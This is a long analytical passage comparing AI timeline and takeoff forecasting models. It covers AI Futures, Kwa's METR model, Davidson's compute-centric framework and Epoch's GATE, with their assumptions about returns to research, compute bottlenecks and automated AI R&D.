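The simpler assumptions from the table above allow a rough estimate of the error. If software is half of progress and AI speeds it up 1.1x, the human-only pace is about 95% of the real one, and the model puts the AC about 5% too close. At 1.3x, it is about 12% too close. For a forecast two years out, these errors amount to between one and three months, which would fit the group's description of the change as minor. At 2x, the AC would be 25% too close and the correction would be eight months. If the group had kept the approximation, the error would have grown as AI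 became more helpful.

The group's preferred method, which extrapolates coding uplift instead of time horizons, can produce a similar error. Its main input is how fast uplift is rising over calendar time, which the full model must convert into a rise per unit of effective compute. If the model underestimates how fast effective compute has been growing, each gain in uplift will appear to require less effective compute than it does, and the predicted AC date will again be too early.

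### When a straight trend understates progress

Leaving out the research speedup altogether because past trends already include it would be an overcorrection. Extending a trend with a constant doubling time assumes a constant amount of help from AI. If that help grows, progress will be faster than the extended trend. In the table's middle row, a rise in the speedup from 1.3x to 5x brings the milestone forward from 40 months to 25, and a forecaster who simply extended the trend would miss the 15-month difference.

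However, a trend can be straight even if AI's help was already growing. Suppose new ideas were getting harder to find, so that software progress without AI would have slowed by about 10% a year, while AI's help grew just enough to make up for it. Software progress would look steady, and extending the trend would be correct for as long as the two effects kept cancelling out. A modeller who added the growth in AI's help but ignored the slowdown would double count that growth, even after dividing future help by present help.

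Johnson's point that research contributed a constant amount could be true either because research was steady without help from AI or because AI was compensating for a slowdown. The group's own estimates suggest that AI's help up to early 2025 was too small to offset more than a small slowdown.

That may not be true of the most recent data. METR attributed most of the recent doubling of pace at Anthropic to AI's work on research. Suppose for simplicity that AI caused all of it, and that software and compute had contributed equally before. Software progress would then be three times as fast as before and make up three quarters of the new pace. A forecaster who took the new pace as the baseline and applied the 3x multiplier to software progress again would cut the remaining time by 60%. One who kept extending the older trend would expect to wait twice as long as the new pace implies.

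## Why does doubling research labour not double the pace of progress?

A company that doubles its research labour progresses less than twice as fast, for two reasons. Improvements get harder to find as software gets better, so the gain in pace fades. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so the gain is less than twofold from the start. A forecaster who ignores either effect will overestimate how much a given speedup of research work changes the forecast date.

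### Diminishing returns

Economists describe the first effect with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain innovation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build their models of AI research on it. In a simple form, it is

growth rate of S = R × S^(−β)

*S* is software efficiency relative to a starting year. If today's algorithms can match the starting year's results with a third of the compute, *S* is 3. *R* is research effort, which combines the researchers' work with the experiments they run. The exponent β measures diminishing returns. Each time *S* doubles, the company needs 2^β times as much effort to keep *S* growing at the same percentage rate. That means twice the effort if β = 1 and no extra effort if β = 0.

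Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that economist Paul Romer's well-known growth model is the special case with β = 0. In that model, doubling research effort permanently doubles the growth rate. With any β above zero, the increase in the growth rate fades over time.

Suppose software efficiency has been growing steadily at 5x a year and β is 0.65. Kwa starts from the same growth rate in METR's simple timeline model, and 0.65 is the middle of his range for β. The examples below are illustrative arithmetic on these inputs, not results that Kwa published. To keep the pace steady, effort must have been growing about 2.8x a year. If the company now doubles its effort on top of that growth, software at first improves twice as fast. But the company also reaches the harder problems sooner, so the pace falls to 1.4 times the old one after six months, 1.2 times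 after a year, and less than 1.1 times after two years.

The company keeps the extra progress it made in the meantime. Its software ends up 2^(1/β) times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, because twice the effort can sustain the old growth rate when S^β is twice as high. With β = 0.65, that is a factor of 2.9, or about eight months of progress at 5x a year. At the ends of Kwa's range, permanently doubling effort gains 17 months (β = 0.3) or 5 months (β = 1).

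The AI R&D progress multiplier doesn't show this fading, because it compares two companies that start with the same software. A company with constant help from AI progresses faster than one without it by the same factor at every level of *S*, but its pace falls relative to the old trend. AI 2027's timeline model applied the multiplier to the trend as if the gain would last, so allowing for diminishing returns makes its dates later.

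### Experiments need compute

Doubling labour alone doesn't double effort, so the doubling of effort assumed above was generous. A researcher with twice as many ideas but the same number of chips can't test any more of them at full size. Kwa gives labour and compute separate exponents, and at the midpoints of his ranges, effort grows as labour^0.21. Doubling labour then raises effort by a factor of only 1.16. This reduces the lasting gain in efficiency from 2.9x to 1.25x, and a 1.25x gain is equivalent to a little under two months of progress.

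The labour exponent is uncertain. Greenblatt's figure of 0.55 is much higher than Kwa's, and OpenAI's spending gives an exponent of a third. The table shows the effect of a permanent doubling of labour at each value, again with β = 0.65 and growth of 5x a year.

| Labour exponent | Pace at first | Lasting gain in efficiency | Months of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (compute not needed) | 2x | 2.9x | 8.0 |
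| 0.55 | 1.46x | 1.8x | 4.4 |
| 1/3 | 1.26x | 1.4x | 2.7 |
| 0.21 | 1.16x | 1.25x | 1.7 |

If a milestone depends on effective compute, its date moves by less than the last column suggests, because growth in compute also contributes to reaching the milestone. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029. With software growing 5x a year, effective compute grows 13x a year. At that rate, the gain in the first row brings the milestone forward by five months, and the gain in the last row brings it forward by one month.

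### Why the growth of the speedup matters more than its level

With Kwa's exponent, every doubling of research labour eventually puts progress 1.7 months further ahead, whether labour goes from 1x to 2x or from 32x to 64x. An AI system that makes researchers four times as productive and never improves therefore puts progress 3.3 months ahead in total, however long the company uses it. If AI instead gives no help at first but then doubles researchers' productivity every year, it overtakes the constant 4x during the third year and keeps extending its lead. While productivity keeps doubling each year, software improves about 14% faster than it otherwise would, or 36% faster with Greenblatt's exponent.

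New evidence about how fast the research labour uplift is rising should usually change a forecast more than new evidence about its current level. Learning that uplift is 2x today rather than 1.5x shifts the forecast by less than a month. Learning that it doubles every six months rather than every year adds three doublings over three years, which eventually shift the forecast by five months. The current level matters more in a method like Kokotajlo's, which extrapolates coding uplift to a threshold, because it determines how far uplift still has to rise.

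### Cobb-Douglas and CES

The exponents above come from a Cobb-Douglas production function, the simplest standard way of combining two inputs:

effort = compute^γ × labour^(1−γ)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much compute matters. Each one per cent increase in labour raises effort by a constant percentage, however much labour the company already has, so unlimited labour would give unlimited effort even with a fixed stock of chips.

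A CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") adds a parameter for how well one input can replace the other:

effort = (γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. At σ = 1 the CES function becomes Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a company with enough labour can do without more compute. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer input caps output.

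For small changes, the choice hardly matters. The next table shows the factor by which effort rises as labour grows, with compute fixed and both inputs weighted equally (γ = 0.5).

| Labour multiplied by | Substitutes (σ = 2.58) | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | Mild complements (ρ = −0.2, σ = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 35 | 10 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 3,200 | 100 | 15 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 |

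Knowing exactly what doubling labour does today would not tell a forecaster which of the last two columns is right. But the number of AI workers could grow thousands of times over while a company waits for new data centres, and at that scale the two columns show very different rates of progress. The ceiling in the last column matches one in Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, which calculates that with ρ = −0.2, unlimited superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold.

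The AI Futures Model uses a median ρ of −0.15, which with equal weights would put the ceiling at about 100x. When Kwa asked why the group had not used Cobb-Douglas, Lifland said it gives infinite progress if compute becomes infinite while labour stays the same, which he found implausible. Kwa finds this less implausible. He also argues that the choice makes little difference to his own dates, because the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the years he models. The table partly supports him. With 100 times the labour, Cobb-Douglas gives a 10-fold speedup and mild complements give a 6-fold one, and with the earlier values that difference amounts to about six months of software progress. The choice would matter more with strong complements, because as σ approaches zero, labour stops helping at all once compute is the scarcer input.

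Some modellers instead apply CES to the tasks within research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats these tasks as complements, so the tasks only humans can do limit the gains from speeding up the rest. It leaves out experimental compute, so its conditions for an intelligence explosion cover only the question of when AI labour can replace human labour.

### How strong are the returns to research?

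Historical data are rarely enough to estimate β by itself, so researchers estimate the "returns to research", *r*, instead. If a company permanently doubles all its research inputs, software eventually becomes 2^r times as efficient. When effort rises in proportion to the inputs, *r* is 1/β.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found returns of around 1.25 in several areas of software, including computer vision and computer chess. Epoch's *GATE* (2025) relies on that figure. It assumes that doubling research spending less than doubles effort, with an exponent of 0.4, and divides that exponent by 1.25 to get 0.32 for its version of β. It allows for about a factor of ten of uncertainty.

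Ho and Whitfill (2025) extended the method to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language processing as a stand-in for the number of researchers, and compared its growth with estimates of how fast software in each field had improved. Their central estimates of *r* ran from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models was roughly 1.1 to 3.2, and the widest of the three intervals was 0.4 to 2.7.

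These intervals are wide partly because Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of software progress for each field, rather than a year-by-year series. The fits also gave some odd exponents. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average them across the three fields and get 1.01 for β and 1.40 for the exponent on research labour. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace by 2.6. Ho and Whitfill consider an exponent above 1 unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of the two exponents is more reliable than either alone.

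Their second method used OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025 instead of papers. Compute spending grew about 3.7x a year and staff about 2.3x, while training efficiency improved about 3x. Weighting compute at two thirds gives returns of about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues similarly get about 1 by comparing 3x yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency with 3x yearly growth in research inputs. But they also list an estimate of 10x a year for algorithmic progress, which would raise the returns to 2.1.

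If effort rises in proportion to inputs, the two papers' central figures correspond to a β between about 0.5 and 1.05. β would be near 0.3, the low end of Kwa's range, only if returns were at the very top of the interval for language models.

Estimates of the returns to research have known biases in both directions. Counting only AI companies' research inputs makes the returns look too low, because the companies also borrow ideas from universities, where inputs have probably grown more slowly. Leaving out progress after pre-training has the same effect. But Chan and colleagues warn that software improved while compute was growing rapidly. Some of the gains may have needed that compute, in which case the historical returns are too high for a company with a fixed supply of chips. The Jones equation also comes from economies where research inputs grow by a few per cent a year, and it doesn't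 limit how much research a company can do in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an afternoon.

All these estimates are for labour and compute growing together. The returns to labour alone equal these estimates multiplied by labour's exponent in a Cobb-Douglas function, which in competitive markets should match labour's share of spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute's share was 59%. Ho and Whitfill get about 75% after counting only research staff and including equity. They settle on two thirds for compute, which leaves a third for labour. This cuts the returns to labour to a third of the original estimates and puts every central estimate below 1. The result for the OpenAI data is about 0.32. Kwa's midpoints give the same number (0.21 ÷ 0.65), though his inputs are partly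 educated guesses.

Once AI does all the research and compute stays fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if these returns exceed 1. Chan and colleagues ignore the compute bottleneck in their main calculation and find that each doubling of software efficiency would take 76% as long as the last, making progress ten times as fast in about a year and a half. If their labour exponent is cut to a third, as Ho and Whitfill suggest, each doubling takes about 46% longer than the last. AI would still speed up research, but the acceleration would fade without more chips.

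### Can labour replace compute?

Spending shares only show the effect of a small change in labour. Whether labour and compute are complements depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the first attempt to estimate σ for frontier AI companies. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by greatly increasing their compute per employee, that would suggest compute can substitute for labour.

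Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they used raw compute as the input, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. In a second version, the input was the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

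The second result held in every check, but the first was less stable. It fell to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. A value below 1 indicates complements, but 0.89 is too close to 1 to rule out Cobb-Douglas.

Both versions are hard to trust. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, which instead fell to zero. The second version requires data on how much compute went to research each year, which the companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch estimate that is close to the reverse, with 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute going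 to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor for every company and year, σ is unaffected, but a change in the true ratio over the decade could distort it badly. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. As a cheap alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

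### Would abundant AI labour need less compute?

Those who expect compute to be a tight constraint argue that experiments have to grow with the models they inform, because an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute but fairly small ones at low compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also make the frontier training run more productive by the same factor, so a given stock of chips still supports the same number of frontier-sized experiments. Training runs can also take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't shorten them.

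The reply is that this describes how people do research when researchers are scarce. With abundant AI labour, a company could plan each experiment more carefully, drop weak ideas before testing them, and favour research that needs few chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* also points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. This answers the objection if small experiments are informative, but not if every experiment must be run near frontier scale.

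Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. If a company could learn as much from runs a thousandth of the frontier size as from full-size runs, it could do a thousand times as many useful experiments. But Whitfill and Wu note that such a fixed advantage does not change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To prevent compute from limiting progress, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating as models grew.

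History gives the reply some support. The ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, which would be unlikely if ρ for raw compute were strongly negative. This is weaker evidence about frontier-sized experiments, because companies' largest training runs grew along with their compute.

Timelines also depend on which kind of AI labour becomes abundant first. AI coders can save some compute directly. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. But the larger savings in the reply come from choosing better experiments, which takes the kind of judgment that models lacked in METR's evaluation-design test and that an automated coder could still lack. The reply is therefore more convincing for the period after AI can direct research than for the years before an automated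 coder exists, when much of the extra labour would go into writing code for experiments that still need chips.

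## How much does Davidson's compute-centric model depend on automated research?

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's biological anchors by letting AI help with research before it can do everything itself. His best guess for AI that could do all of the world's cognitive work was 2044. Without that help, the same assumptions give a date between about 2050 and 2053.

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) mainly estimates how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them, a period he calls takeoff. He weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. A task counts as automated once companies could profitably hand it to AI within a year and the world has enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does it. These tasks include far more than coding, so his dates should be later than those for an automated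 coder (AC) or superhuman coder (SC), even under the same assumptions about progress.

### From compute to a date

Davidson starts by estimating the compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. His median is 10^36 arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms. This is ten times Cotra's best guess for transformative AI, because Davidson thinks full automation is harder. The largest training run by July 2022 had used about 3 × 10^24 operations, so effective compute still had to grow by about 11.5 orders of magnitude.

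He then estimates how much less effective compute AI would need to do only 20% of the tasks. His best guess for this gap is four orders of magnitude, which puts the 20% mark at 10^32, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence is weak and inconsistent. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make the gap about five orders of magnitude. The relationship between brain size and IQ in humans suggests a gap of about two.

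The gap also determines the rest of the automation curve, because in the model the distance from 1% to 20% of tasks is half the gap, or two orders of magnitude. AI therefore can't do even 1% of tasks until effective compute reaches 10^30, almost halfway through the 11.5 orders of magnitude.

Automating a fraction *f* of research tasks frees people to work on the rest, which multiplies research effort by 1/(1 − *f*), as in Kwa's model. AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did. Under Davidson's best guess about how well one task can make up for another (a CES function with ρ = −0.5), the two effects together multiply effort by at most 1/(1 − *f*)³. Research effort therefore rises by a factor of 1.25 to 2 when AI does 20% of the tasks, 2 to 8 when it does half, and 4 to 64 when it does three quarters. Davidson assumes that research is somewhat easier to automate than the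 rest of the economy, so AI might do 40% of research tasks when it can do 20% of economic tasks.

The model next turns research effort into efficiency. Each doubling of cumulative spending on software research makes software about 2.4 times as efficient (2^1.25, which corresponds to a β of 0.8). Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys. Both returns decline as technology approaches physical limits.

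Finally, investment grows faster once AI can do about 6% of tasks, which is when Davidson expects companies and governments to "wake up" to its value. Human effort then grows 17% a year instead of 4% in hardware research, and 25% instead of 20% in software research. World spending on AI chips doubles every three years, and the largest training run uses a growing share of those chips, up to a cap. This is also a feedback loop, because better AI attracts money that pays for better AI, but it would work even if AI never did any research.

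Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the online version of Davidson's model, where users can change the inputs. Epoch wrote the code and ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Davidson's summary gives a median date of 2043, while *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045.

The best guess of 2044 leaves out the possibility that AI could make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer about each problem. Davidson found that including this possibility would make the date about five years earlier, 2039, which may be why the AI Futures Project gives 2040 as the model's original date. The 2043 median already includes it, and Davidson gives this as one reason that median is ten years earlier than the 2053 date Cotra's method gives for full automation.

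### What happens without automation

Davidson first estimated takeoff with a simple calculation that assumes people build better AI but use it only for demonstrations. Giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips covers one of the four orders of magnitude. Better software, better chips and more spending cover the other three at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts about eight years.

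The full model has more bottlenecks and gives a longer takeoff. *Takeoff speeds report*, the full-length version of Davidson's work, includes five scenarios that he ran with and without automation. The table shows how many years each scenario takes to get from 20% to 100% of tasks.

| Scenario | Economic tasks, with automation | Economic tasks, without | Research tasks, with automation | Research tasks, without |
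|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium timelines, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| Short timelines, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Long timelines, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 | 18.0 | 56.8 |
| Medium timelines, inputs that speed up takeoff | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Medium timelines, inputs that slow down takeoff | 27.0 | 46.5 | 32.3 | 49.4 |

Davidson estimates that automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast overall, though the ratio in these runs varies from 1.5 to 4.5. The largest ratio, for economic tasks in the short scenario, may have little to do with research. When the compute requirement is low, AI can learn to do a job before the world has enough chips to replace everyone who does it. Without automation, the wait for those chips would be long, which probably explains why economic tasks take almost twice as long as research tasks in that run.

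One can use these takeoff lengths to estimate a date. In the best-guess case, AI can do all tasks in 2044 and takeoff lasts five years, so AI can do 20% of them in about 2039. If takeoff lasted 14 years instead, it would end in about 2053. The date should be slightly later, since AI also gives some help before it reaches 20%.

Davidson's comparison with Cotra's biological anchors model gives a smaller effect. For the same compute requirement, his model gives 2044 and hers gives 2050. Davidson estimates that help from AI brings the date forward by about six years and faster growth in training budgets by about two, while other changes push it later. Removing only the help from AI would therefore move his date to about 2050. This is less direct evidence than the paired runs, because the size of each effect can depend on the order of the changes.

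Both estimates probably exaggerate the importance of automated research. In Davidson's model, AI also automates ordinary work, which makes the world richer and increases spending on chips. The runs without automation remove this effect as well as AI's help with research. They keep the surge in human investment, so the 14-year takeoff is the model's result for rising investment with no help from AI.

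AI did almost none of the research in 2022, so removing the speedup from this model has nearly the same effect as freezing it at its 2022 level.

### Help that arrives late

The simulations also show when progress speeds up. The table gives median doubling times in years, counting back from the date when AI could do all tasks.

| Years before full automation | Software efficiency | Computing power per dollar | World output |
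|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Software progress speeds up by only about a fifth between ten and five years before the end. Its pace then doubles over the next three years and increases sixfold in the year after that. Rising human investment causes part of this, but the steep final increase comes mainly from AI. Davidson says the model's world output grows too fast because the model includes no delays in putting AI to work.

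So most of the time before full automation passes with little help from AI. The 20% mark is 7.5 orders of magnitude above the largest training run of 2022, and closing that gap takes until about 2039. Even if AI made research infinitely fast from then on, full automation could come only another five years earlier. An even earlier date would require AI to help sooner or the inputs to grow faster for other reasons.

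A narrower gap between the 20% mark and full automation delays AI's help. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson tried different inputs while keeping the compute requirement for full automation fixed, and shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by three. In the best-guess case, a three-year takeoff would thus start in 2044, five years later than before, and end in 2047, three years later than before. This is the closest of his results to a reduced speedup. The faster takeoff goes with a later date for full automation because AI spends fewer years helping along the way.

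Davidson also changed the inputs one at a time and ranked them by their effect on the length of takeoff. The compute requirement had the largest effect and the gap the second largest, ahead of the penalty for doing more research in parallel, the returns to software research, and the relative ease of automating research. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, written comments on a draft, objects that such a ranking can mislead because the effect of one input may depend on the values of the others.

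Lowering the requirement by five orders of magnitude changes the median date at least as much as removing automation does. When Davidson repeated the simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034.

### Why newer data give a much earlier date

The AI Futures Project has since updated the model with newer data and reports that it now gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier than the group's original date of 2040. The change comes from faster growth in compute and algorithms, without any new assumption about how much AI helps researchers.

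Davidson's assumption about software was cautious even in 2023. He assumed that software efficiency would double every 2.5 years. Most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years, but he thought progress on training fully general AI might be slower. He estimated that a less cautious figure would bring the date forward by two to five years. By comparison, Kwa's starting rate of 5x a year is a doubling every five months.

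Compute also grew faster than in Davidson's model. Once the largest training run has reached its maximum share of chips, Davidson's inputs imply that its compute grows about 1.6x a year, compared with 2.6x in Kwa's model. One reason is that companies increased spending before the "wake-up" point, when AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks. AI that capable would be worth about $3 trillion a year. The leading AI companies' revenue was still far below that in late 2025, but OpenAI's spending on compute had been growing 3.7x a year since 2022.

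A rough calculation shows how much the inputs matter on their own. At Kwa's rates, effective compute grows 13x a year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. Starting from the largest training run of mid-2022, it would grow by the 11.5 orders of magnitude Davidson requires in a little over ten years, by late 2032. That is 11 years earlier than Davidson's best guess, even though his guess includes growth in AI's help with research and this calculation does not.

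| Growth of inputs | AI's help removed or constant | AI's help grows |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 assumptions | 2050–2053 | 2044 |
| Kwa's rates | Late 2032 | About 2030 |

For the last entry, the final four orders of magnitude would take 3.6 years at Kwa's rates. If automation made that stretch 2.5 times as fast, as in Davidson's model, it would take about a year and a half, so the loop would save roughly two years instead of six to nine. The same proportional speedup saves less time when takeoff would be short anyway. In Davidson's fastest scenario, for example, automation shortens takeoff from 0.9 years to 0.4.

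The late-2032 date depends on the inputs continuing to grow this fast. Kwa assumes compute will grow at his rate only until 2029, and a slowdown after that would delay the date and leave more time for automated research to save. His software rate may also include some help from AI, though estimates of that help for 2024 were below 10%. The larger uncertainty is whether efficiency gains in today's language models bring fully general AI closer at the same rate, which Davidson had doubted.

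### Objections and Davidson's replies

Critics disagree about whether the model's dates are too early or too late. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* gives five arguments for later dates. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* thought there was a good chance of much earlier ones.

That reviewer distrusted the comparison with the brain and wouldn't have been surprised if artificial networks could match the brain with 1% as many connections. In that case, AI systems in 2022 would have been within a factor of ten of the size needed. The reviewer also thought a new technique might suddenly bring full automation within reach. One example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. This improves results, but measurements of training efficiency don't capture the improvement.

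Davidson accepts that the requirement is very uncertain and that his median is higher than some people's. He partly addresses the objection by running the model with a lower requirement, which shows the result for someone who rejects his anchor. That run doesn't address the point about new techniques, because the model assumes that AI improves smoothly with more effective compute. Davidson gives about a 6% chance of a jump somewhere around human level that is worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

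The reviewer also questioned whether one can multiply compute by software efficiency. In a study of the transformer and an older architecture, the LSTM, the transformer's advantage grew with compute. If that pattern held up to 10^36 operations, the efficiency gain from switching to the transformer would be about 150 times larger than the model allows, a difference equal to nearly five years of progress at the model's pre-2039 pace. One comparison between two architectures can't support an extrapolation over twelve orders of magnitude. But if the effect is real, it brings the date forward even if AI doesn't speed up research.

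Another objection is that AI in the model automates a fixed list of tasks in a fixed order as effective compute grows. In reality, new kinds of work appear, and automating one task can make related tasks easier to automate. Davidson replies in his full report that new work can be treated as a new use for tasks already on the list. Tasks that AI can't do become more important in the model as AI automates the others, which has a similar effect to adding new tasks. He likes this answer but still worries that the fixed list could cause other problems.

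He agrees with the point about neighbouring tasks. He thinks that including it would make both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely, but that the effect is small compared with his uncertainty about the compute requirements.

The reviewer thought Davidson had underestimated the gap between the compute AI needs to start helping and the compute it needs for full automation. Some of Davidson's evidence gives only a minimum size for this gap. The brain-size comparison, for example, treats ability as a single scale, so it misses how much easier some jobs are for AI than others. The reviewer argued that Davidson should use the highest of these minimums instead of averaging them with his other estimates. If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap means that AI starts helping sooner, so accepting this criticism would make the date earlier and more dependent on automated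 research.

Economists often expect the tasks AI can't do to limit overall progress. Davidson used to give this argument more weight, but now thinks that AI able to do 90% of cognitive tasks would speed up its own development and attract so much investment that the last 10% would soon be automated too. His formula supports this view as far as labour is concerned, since automating 90% of research tasks raises effort at least tenfold by letting people concentrate on the remaining tenth.

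However, this assumes that people can move to the remaining tasks immediately, which Davidson lists as a limitation. It also assumes that compute for experiments keeps up with labour. If labour grew tenfold but compute stayed fixed, research effort would rise by a factor of 1.6 with Kwa's exponent, or 2.2 with the exponent from OpenAI's spending. Davidson's model does allow a shortage of compute to hold back software research, but if the shortage is as severe as those exponents imply, automation would save fewer years than his runs suggest.

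The model also ignores the time it takes to put AI to work. The reviewer pointed out that progress can't accelerate without limit if each improvement takes a minimum time to come into use. Davidson expects only short delays in AI research and chip production, because neither involves customers who might distrust AI and both face less regulation. That assumption seems reasonable for software research, where companies can use a new model internally as soon as they have trained it. It is less convincing for hardware, because a better chip design helps only after factories have made the chips. In his simulations, hardware speeds up almost as much as software in the final years.

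## What makes the dates early in Epoch's GATE model?

Epoch AI released GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025. In its feedback loop, which differs from Davidson's, AI makes the world richer and a richer world spends more on AI. With the default settings, AI can do every task in the economy by 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. That is ten years before Davidson's best guess, though GATE includes no AI researchers. Its dates are early mainly because the world in the model starts spending trillions of dollars a year on chips in 2025.

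### From investment to automation and back

*GATE* describes an economy run by an imaginary planner who wants to maximise people's long-run consumption. Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research. The planner also decides how much of the world's compute goes to training AI and how much to running it.

Chips and software together determine effective compute. As the largest training run grows, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks. Compute set aside for running AI then supplies "digital workers" for those tasks, while people move to the rest. With more workers, the economy produces more, and the planner has more to invest the following year.

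The planner also knows from the start that AI will eventually be able to do everything, so it invests before AI earns money. In *GATE*'s default run, it immediately puts about a fifth of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI.

### Money does the research

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) groups GATE with Davidson's model and describes both as modelling how automated AI research would shorten timelines, by splitting software and hardware research into many tasks. That is a fair description of Davidson's model, but GATE's equation for software progress has no tasks in it:

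growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

*S* is software efficiency, θ sets the starting pace, and φ measures diminishing returns, as β did earlier. Hardware progress follows an equation of the same form, and both kinds of progress slow as they approach a technical limit. The only input to research is money, which *GATE* justifies as a simplification that avoids tracking human and AI labour separately.

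In GATE, AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for chips and research. The model leaves out a second feedback loop, in which AI does research that people used to do. One can defend the AI Futures Project's description on the grounds that research spending is a share of output that AI workers helped to produce, so AI labour does reach research indirectly. But even AI that could replace every researcher would help GATE's software research only by adding to output, just as any other source of the same output would.

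In GATE, the exponent λ sets how much software progress speeds up when research spending rises. Epoch starts from 0.4, an estimate of how progress responds to the number of researchers, based mainly on the chess program Stockfish. It then multiplies this by 0.35, because extra money partly bids up the price of research instead of buying more of it. The resulting λ of 0.14 means that doubling research spending makes progress only 10% faster. AIs that do research should relieve this shortage of researchers, since a company could run more copies instead of competing for scarce people. GATE leaves out this effect and keeps λ at 0.14 even after AI can do every job.

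In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), two of GATE's developers, accept that the model therefore can't produce a software intelligence explosion in the usual sense, with AI rapidly improving its own software while the economy grows normally. Software could improve that fast in GATE only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000% a year.

### Why the compute requirement is closer than it looks

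The default compute requirement for full automation is 10^36.5 operations, slightly more than Davidson's. Epoch AI takes the default from Cotra's report and considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 plausible. The largest training run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10^25 operations, 10.8 orders of magnitude below the default.

Part of that gap closes without any technical progress, because GATE lets AI make up for a smaller training run by using more compute on each problem. The default allows up to five extra orders of magnitude per problem, and every two reduce the training compute needed by one. This covers 2.5 of the 10.8 orders of magnitude, so the training run only has to reach 10^34.

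At the start, the world's AI chips can also do 10^28 operations a year, 200 times as many as the largest training run used. The planner can switch those chips to training, which covers another 2.3 orders of magnitude. The remaining six have to come from more chips, better chips and better software.

Automating the first new tasks takes even less compute. The default "FLOP gap", the range of effective compute over which automation rises to 100%, is 55% of the distance from the starting training run to the full requirement. After the allowance for extra thinking, automation starts to rise once the training run reaches about 10^28 FLOP, roughly what the existing chips could do in a year.

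The planner's main constraint in GATE is the cost of expanding chip production quickly, which rises with roughly the fourth power of the speed of expansion. With the starting values, spending $200 billion in the first year adds about 130% to the stock of chips, and spending a hundred times as much adds about 510%. About 30% of the existing chips also wear out each year.

GATE's default assumptions about research progress are conservative. Software efficiency initially grows 70% a year, compared with fivefold growth in Kwa's model, and can improve by at most a factor of 10,000. Hardware efficiency initially grows 27.5% a year.

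### Is 2034 right, and what does it depend on?

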